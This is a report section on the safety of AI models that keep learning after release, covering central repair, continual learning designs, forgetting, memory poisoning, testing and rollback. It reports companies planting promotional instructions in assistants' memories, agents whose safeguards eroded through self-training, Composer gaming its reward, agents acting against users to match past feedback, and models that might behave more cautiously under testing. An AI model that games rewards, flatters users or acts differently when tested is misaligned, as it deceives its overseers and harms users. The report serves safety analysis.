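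A session is the closest thing to a lifetime for a model with frozen weights and no external memory. A copy that meets an exploit at most once per session cannot use what it learned from the encounter, much like a short-lived animal. Memory that carries over between sessions effectively lengthens the copy's life and makes learning more worthwhile.

Immune systems are a closer comparison because they defend against attackers. Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, asked which kind of immunity lets a population grow fastest. In their model, a pathogen appears with probability α and disappears with probability β from one generation to the next. Its frequency and characteristic timescale are

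π = α/(α + β) and τ = −1/ln(1 − α − β)

A pathogen with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4 is present in 20% of generations and has a timescale of about 1.4 generations. An infected organism has fewer offspring if it is unprotected. Protection reduces that loss, but the organism has to maintain it even when the pathogen is absent, and stronger protection takes more to maintain.

Mayer and colleagues found sharp boundaries between the best strategies. The table simplifies their results, and its last column adds an analogy they don't draw.

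| Pathogen | Best defence | Example in nature | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived and rare | Cheap to maintain, builds up after infection | Adaptive immunity in vertebrates | Learning through context and notes |
| Short-lived and frequent | Strong, inherited and always active | Innate immunity | Safeguards trained in before release |
| Long-lasting and rare | Acquired from an encounter, then inherited | CRISPR immunity in bacteria | Repair based on reported failures |
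| Long-lasting and frequent | Gained and lost at random, so some individuals are always protected | Bacteria that switch virus receptors on and off | Running several different models |

CRISPR immunity lets a bacterium store a piece of a virus's genetic material and pass it on to its descendants. It resembles central repair because one encounter changes what later generations inherit. It also works best against rare, long-lasting threats, as central repair does in the break-even model. The resemblance is partial because a bacterium protects its own descendants, while a developer can also protect copies that are already running. Mayer and colleagues left transfer of protection between living individuals out of their model.

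Mayer and colleagues' results favour inherited protection against frequent, short-lived pathogens, whereas the break-even model favours separate learning against frequent exploits. One reason for the difference is that the break-even model assumes one harm makes a person completely immune, with no further loss. In Mayer and colleagues' model, an organism with adaptive immunity is still worse off whenever the pathogen is present. This is similar to the earlier case in which some attempts succeed even after a person has learned. In that case, central repair does better at every frequency if more than about 6% of attempts still succeed after learning.

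The break-even model also leaves out the ongoing harm a defence can do. Suppose that after the fix, false alarms add a thousandth of a harm per copy per day. Central repair then does best against exploits that each copy meets between about once a month and once every two years. Against rarer exploits, the false alarms do more damage than the exploit, and it is better to let the few victims learn for themselves. Mayer and colleagues similarly found that burdensome permanent protection isn't worthwhile against rare, short-lived pathogens.

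Whether an exploit is short-lived depends on how quickly a developer can deliver a fix. If new weights came every ten weeks, an exploit that lasts three weeks would be over before the next update, but a system prompt that could be changed overnight would let the developer respond in time. A developer who can deliver fixes quickly can therefore centrally repair exploits that would otherwise be left to individual learning.

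Mayer and colleagues assume an infinite population and particular costs in their main results. In simulations, the boundaries held for populations as small as 1,000. In smaller populations, adaptive immunity generally did better than CRISPR-like immunity. This fits the finding that central repair needs many copies, although the reasons differ.

The comparison is weakest where attackers respond to a defence. Pathogens in this model come and go at random, and Mayer and colleagues leave out how pathogens and hosts evolve in response to each other. A person attacking a repaired AI model looks for whatever the repair missed, as the adversaries did in Go. The theory can help a developer decide whether a threat is common and lasting enough to justify a permanent defence, but it can't predict how many variants of the threat will get past that defence.

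## Models that keep learning after release

Continual learning means updating a model's weights from its experience after release. It could correct a weakness within hours, whereas a fix from the developer requires reports, engineers and approval, which can take weeks. A shop worker who realizes in the evening how a customer cheated her is harder to cheat the next morning. Similarly, if a customer talked a shop's ordering assistant into a false discount on Monday, the assistant might refuse him on Tuesday, even without a note about him or a new version from the developer.

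That assumes the assistant learned the right lesson, which isn't obvious when the customer left happy and the sale went through. It also matters which copies of the assistant learn from the encounter.

### Three designs

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system can learn separately for each user or centrally, by updating a single model. Separate learning makes the copies' weights diverge, whereas central learning pools the copies' experience and gives them all the same new weights. With central learning, the developer can also choose which experience to train on and test the new weights before any copy gets them.

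The table applies the four questions from the start of the report to each design, assuming that the model learns the right lesson.

| Question | Each copy learns alone | One shared stream | Filtered stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the first attempt work? | As often as before | Less often, if other copies have already met the trick | As with the shared stream, after a delay for review |
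| How often does the trick work again on the same target? | Less often, once that copy has learned | As often as before until the next update, then less often | The same, with a longer wait |
| How many others does it work on? | Most copies that haven't met it | All copies until the update, then few | All copies until the reviewed update, then few |
| How long does it stay open? | Until each copy has had its own bad experience | Hours, if updates are frequent | Hours plus the time for review |

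The break-even model can be used to estimate roughly how much the extra speed helps. The next table shows the harms each copy suffers before a fix arrives (D/N + λR), again assuming a million copies and 1,000 reports.

| Defence | Exploit met every day | Exploit met once every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stream, update after five hours | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| Filtered stream, five hours plus a day of review | 1.21 | 0.013 |
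| Central repair after 18 days | 18 | 0.18 |
| Person or copy that learns alone from one harm | 1 | 1 |

A shared stream could therefore remove the main advantage of individual learning, which was protection against daily exploits. A day of review adds about one harm per copy if the exploit is daily and very little if it is rare. These figures leave out variants, but if an attacker with up to four variants switched to a new one after each update, the shared stream would still result in less harm than relying on a person who learned the general idea from one loss.

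Copies that learn separately may be harder to exploit, because an attacker who rehearses on his own account would be practising on slightly different weights than the target's. This may not protect them much, since they all start from the same weights. In the prompt injection competition, attacks that had worked on the strongest model often worked even on models from other companies.

### Models that already learn from use

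At least one company, Cursor, updates a widely used model from live use several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new set of weights and collect the data for the next one. He writes that most other providers release new models every few months.

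Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, training adjusts all the weights, and Cursor tests the new version before releasing it.

Even these models have frozen weights for a few hours at a time, so a copy of Composer that makes a mistake can't immediately correct its own weights. Cursor's system is a shared stream with a check at the end, so it falls between the second and third designs in the table.

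General-purpose models were further behind. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that frontier models could not yet learn continually at scale, and that this still seemed fairly distant. Google published its most recent method for continual learning on its research blog in October 2026, as research rather than a product.

Some businesses can now buy a version of continual learning. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes a platform from the start-up Trajectory. Customers connect an open model to their own applications and collect data on how well it performs, and the platform retrains it automatically. One customer, Harvey, uses the platform to teach models to analyse contracts. Each customer would then have its own continually learning model, shared among its staff. The founders say that keeping people in control of the training makes this approach safer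 than unsupervised self-improvement.

The benefits measured so far are in usefulness. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't report in either account whether the models became harder to trick.

### Forgetting old lessons

Neural networks store old and new knowledge in the same weights, so training on a new task can damage performance on earlier ones. This is known as catastrophic forgetting (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). A shop's AI assistant that learned to refuse false discount claims might forget how to handle a genuine refund, or how to refuse a far more dangerous request.

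In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) propose a remedy, the method on Google's blog. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in fast-changing components while it is in use. During a scheduled "sleep", it stops taking input and moves this information into previously dormant parameters to avoid overwriting old knowledge. It then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, and trains on the best of them.

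In one test, models learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages. With ordinary fine-tuning, they forgot earlier languages as they learned new ones, while the sleeping model's performance hardly dropped. The other tests covered recall from very long texts, facts from documents, and maths. These results from the method's inventors are encouraging, but none of the tests measured whether a model keeps its safeguards while it learns.

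In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training methods and measured models' safety before and after the models trained on tasks they had set themselves. Safety scores fell in every model that had generated its own training data. In two of the models, the researchers measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and it declined gradually.

Another agent, which operates a computer, had trained itself on tasks it had recently failed. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. It had become more capable but also easier to exploit, though nobody had attacked it.

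Most of these models were small by commercial standards, at 7 to 14 billion weights. The results show what can happen when self-training is designed to improve skills without any attempt to preserve safety. A developer could mix refusals of harmful requests into each update, much as the jailbreak experiment included ordinary conversations to keep its model useful.

### How many examples a lesson takes

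A person may learn about the banknote swap from one bad experience, but updating a model's weights usually takes far more data. Each of Composer's cycles uses billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues say the reward is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours covers 25 to 33 million. A trick that succeeded 1,000 times during a cycle would make up roughly one request in 30,000. Unless the developer singled those requests out, the model would probably learn little from them because the other examples would outweigh them. A copy learning alone might have only one example of the trick, and perhaps no sign that anything had gone wrong.

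Generated examples can partly make up for this. Inc. Russia reports that Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, teaches a model about new events by updating its weights. A second language model writes news articles about the event, along with questions and right and wrong answers, and the first trains on all of them. The researchers invented elections, disasters and sports results set between 2030 and 2035 so that the models couldn't already know the answers.

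With Synapse, the open model Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. For Gemma 3, the figures were 79.07% and 53.73%. But for exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, looking them up in a database sometimes worked better than updating the model. Similarly, an AI shop assistant that keeps learning might do best to store the general pattern of a fraud in its weights and keep names and sums in its notes.

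Direct edits may need fewer examples than training does. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a model edited its own weights and could draw on 3,000 practice problems with graded answers. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the main series of eight sessions produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that improvements can build on one another. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model made this way.

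The Rio Times also describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. So a small edit can have a large effect if something can identify the right weights. Both experiments used maths problems, where software can check an answer, but a shop that has just given away a discount has no similar way to check whether that was the right decision.

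### Learning as a point of attack

A model that learns from its users gives them some control over what it becomes. Jain offers a simplified version of the reward that trains Tab. A suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if she rejects it, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

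This is positive when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is higher than that. The rule suits Tab because a programmer has little reason to accept code she doesn't want.

If a shop trained its ordering assistant with the same rule, using offers to customers in place of code, a cheat would accept every false discount, so p would be 1. The assistant would score 0.75 each time it gave in, and would learn to give in more often. If the copies shared one stream of updates, those in shops the cheat had never visited would also give in more often.

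The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and said would get smarter through conversation. Users coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay is a weaker example of corrupted learning than its reputation suggests, because some of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated what users told it to say.

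Ten years later, companies are trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. If an attempt worked, the assistant would treat the company as a trusted source in later conversations. All 31 were real businesses, one of which sold security products, and several of the attempts concerned health or financial advice.

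Microsoft doesn't give a success rate. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The attempts show that businesses have a motive to corrupt memory and that ready-made tools let them do it with little effort, but not how many assistants gave biased advice as a result.

Memory can also weaken an agent's safeguards when nobody is trying to corrupt that memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save the strategies it learned, while its weights stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't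 succeed.

The same study tested how agents use records of past success. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of what had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading 2025 models chose an action that fitted the history but went against the user's or the business's interests. A medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, and a customer service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for because refunds had pleased earlier customers.

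The researchers made up the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. But the refunds confirm that an agent can learn generosity from satisfied customers, as the shop assistant did in the calculation based on Tab's reward. GPT-5 resisted these patterns best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, so a model's general ability alone doesn't determine how well it resists them.

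Keeping each agent's memory separate won't always stop a bad lesson from spreading either. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers interacted with autonomous agents, some helpfully and some as attackers. The problems it documents include unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

### Tests of a model that has since changed

Developers and government institutes usually test a model before release, and the results stay informative as long as the model doesn't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continual learning makes those results unreliable. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests by refusing to write malware. After release, users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will come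 to treat an objection as a sign of honesty, and after thousands of conversations it may comply with anyone who objects.

An assistant that keeps learning after release could stop refusing harmful requests even if nobody attacks it, because later learning changes the same weights that store its refusal training, and nothing protects that training. The original test report would still show the assistant refusing. Repeated testing might not solve the problem, because a model that learns from everything could also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

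Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar argument but propose a different kind of test. Evaluators would put a learning system through long series of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. At intervals, they would switch off its learning and measure its capabilities and tendencies. The results would show how the system might develop, and evaluators could use them to train a monitor to predict how a released copy would develop.

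Tests might fail to predict how a model will change after release for two reasons. Small differences in early experience might grow until prediction is impossible, as in long-range weather forecasting. Or the system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the tests might reach only the harmless ones. Finding one harmful path would show that a danger exists, but tests that find only harmless paths can't rule it out. An attacker would also search for paths the evaluators had missed, much as the adversaries in Go searched for rings that KataGo hadn't practised against. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that experiments are the only way to find out how serious these problems are.

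Some of the problem already affects models with frozen weights. The coding agent that became less likely to refuse had the same weights throughout, so testing the model without its notes would have missed the change. Its operator could presumably restore the old behaviour by deleting the notes, but a harmful lesson in the weights has no separate entry to delete and may be mixed with useful lessons from the same day.

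Continual learning could also make it harder to say who should repair a fault. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally between clients. Central repair depends on one organisation having both the skill to detect such a change and control over what the model learns. Here the developer has the skill but no longer has the control, and the agent, who caused the change unintentionally, can't detect it.

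### Information that passes between customers

Today, a company can limit the damage from a manipulated assistant by keeping its sessions separate. An assistant that has read a confidential price list should not open untrusted web pages in the same session if it can also send messages to outsiders. In a new session without the price list, the assistant cannot leak it.

A model that learned from all its customers would weaken that separation. If the price list became part of the training data, some of it might be stored in the weights, and a competitor using the same model might extract it with the right questions. Language models can already reproduce some passages of their training data word for word, so the risk is realistic, although its size would depend on how the developer selected and processed the data. A competitor could also influence the model's answers to other customers by planting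 false claims in conversations that the model later learned from.

A developer could give each customer a small set of extra weights and leave the main model unchanged. Lessons would then stay with the customer who supplied them, and one server could still serve many customers at once. But a shop would no longer benefit from what the model learned when another shop was cheated, and that benefit was the strongest argument for sharing updates. The developer could share lessons only after removing customers' details, but this would require more review and a longer delay. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but the reason they give is that coding habits differ, not that customers need protection from each other.

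### Review and rollback

People learn bad lessons too. Some students in the experiment with app permissions may have learned that ignoring warnings did no harm. Nobody can return those students to their first day, but a developer that kept last week's weights can restore a model to them without finding the harmful lesson in the new ones.

OpenAI's rollback of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best evidence that rollback works in practice. OpenAI trained the update in the ordinary way before release, but partly on users' ratings, so the model still learned bad lessons from users. Review did not stop the update from being released, but rolling it back worked, at least for a fault that was obvious to large numbers of users.

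Composer is updated much more often. Jackson and colleagues describe two bad habits that it learned from flaws in its reward. One was making invalid requests to software tools on tasks that it was likely to fail. Training originally discarded any example that contained an invalid request, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is easier to catch with real users than in simulated training, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it.

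This supports the idea that a company can update a model several times a day and still correct its bad lessons. But this is the company's own account, and both habits made the product visibly worse for its users. By contrast, a customer who has taught a model to give false discounts won't complain about them. To catch that lesson, the developer would need reports from the shop that is losing money, or would need to run a test with invented promises before every update.

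Frequent updates also make those tests more important. An update every five hours comes to about 1,750 a year. If one in a hundred contained a harmful lesson and the tests caught 90% of these, one or two would still reach users each year. Small updates may well do less damage than large ones, and a developer could reverse one within hours of noticing a problem. But if the developer took a week to notice, a rollback would discard up to 34 updates, including any defences the model had learned from them. The developer would then have to retrain the model on that week's experience without the harmful part.

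The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several measures, including a log of what a model has learned and automatic retesting whenever its behaviour drifts too far from that of the tested version. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose limits on how much a system can learn before someone checks it, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor raises an alarm. Neither group reports testing these measures against attackers.

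All these measures are much easier to apply when copies share their updates. A developer that releases one new set of weights every five hours has about five sets to test each day. If a million copies each changed their own weights once a day, the developer would have a million sets to test, and Pacchiardi and colleagues consider full testing at that scale infeasible. Review therefore gives the least protection when copies update separately, which is the design closest to how people learn.
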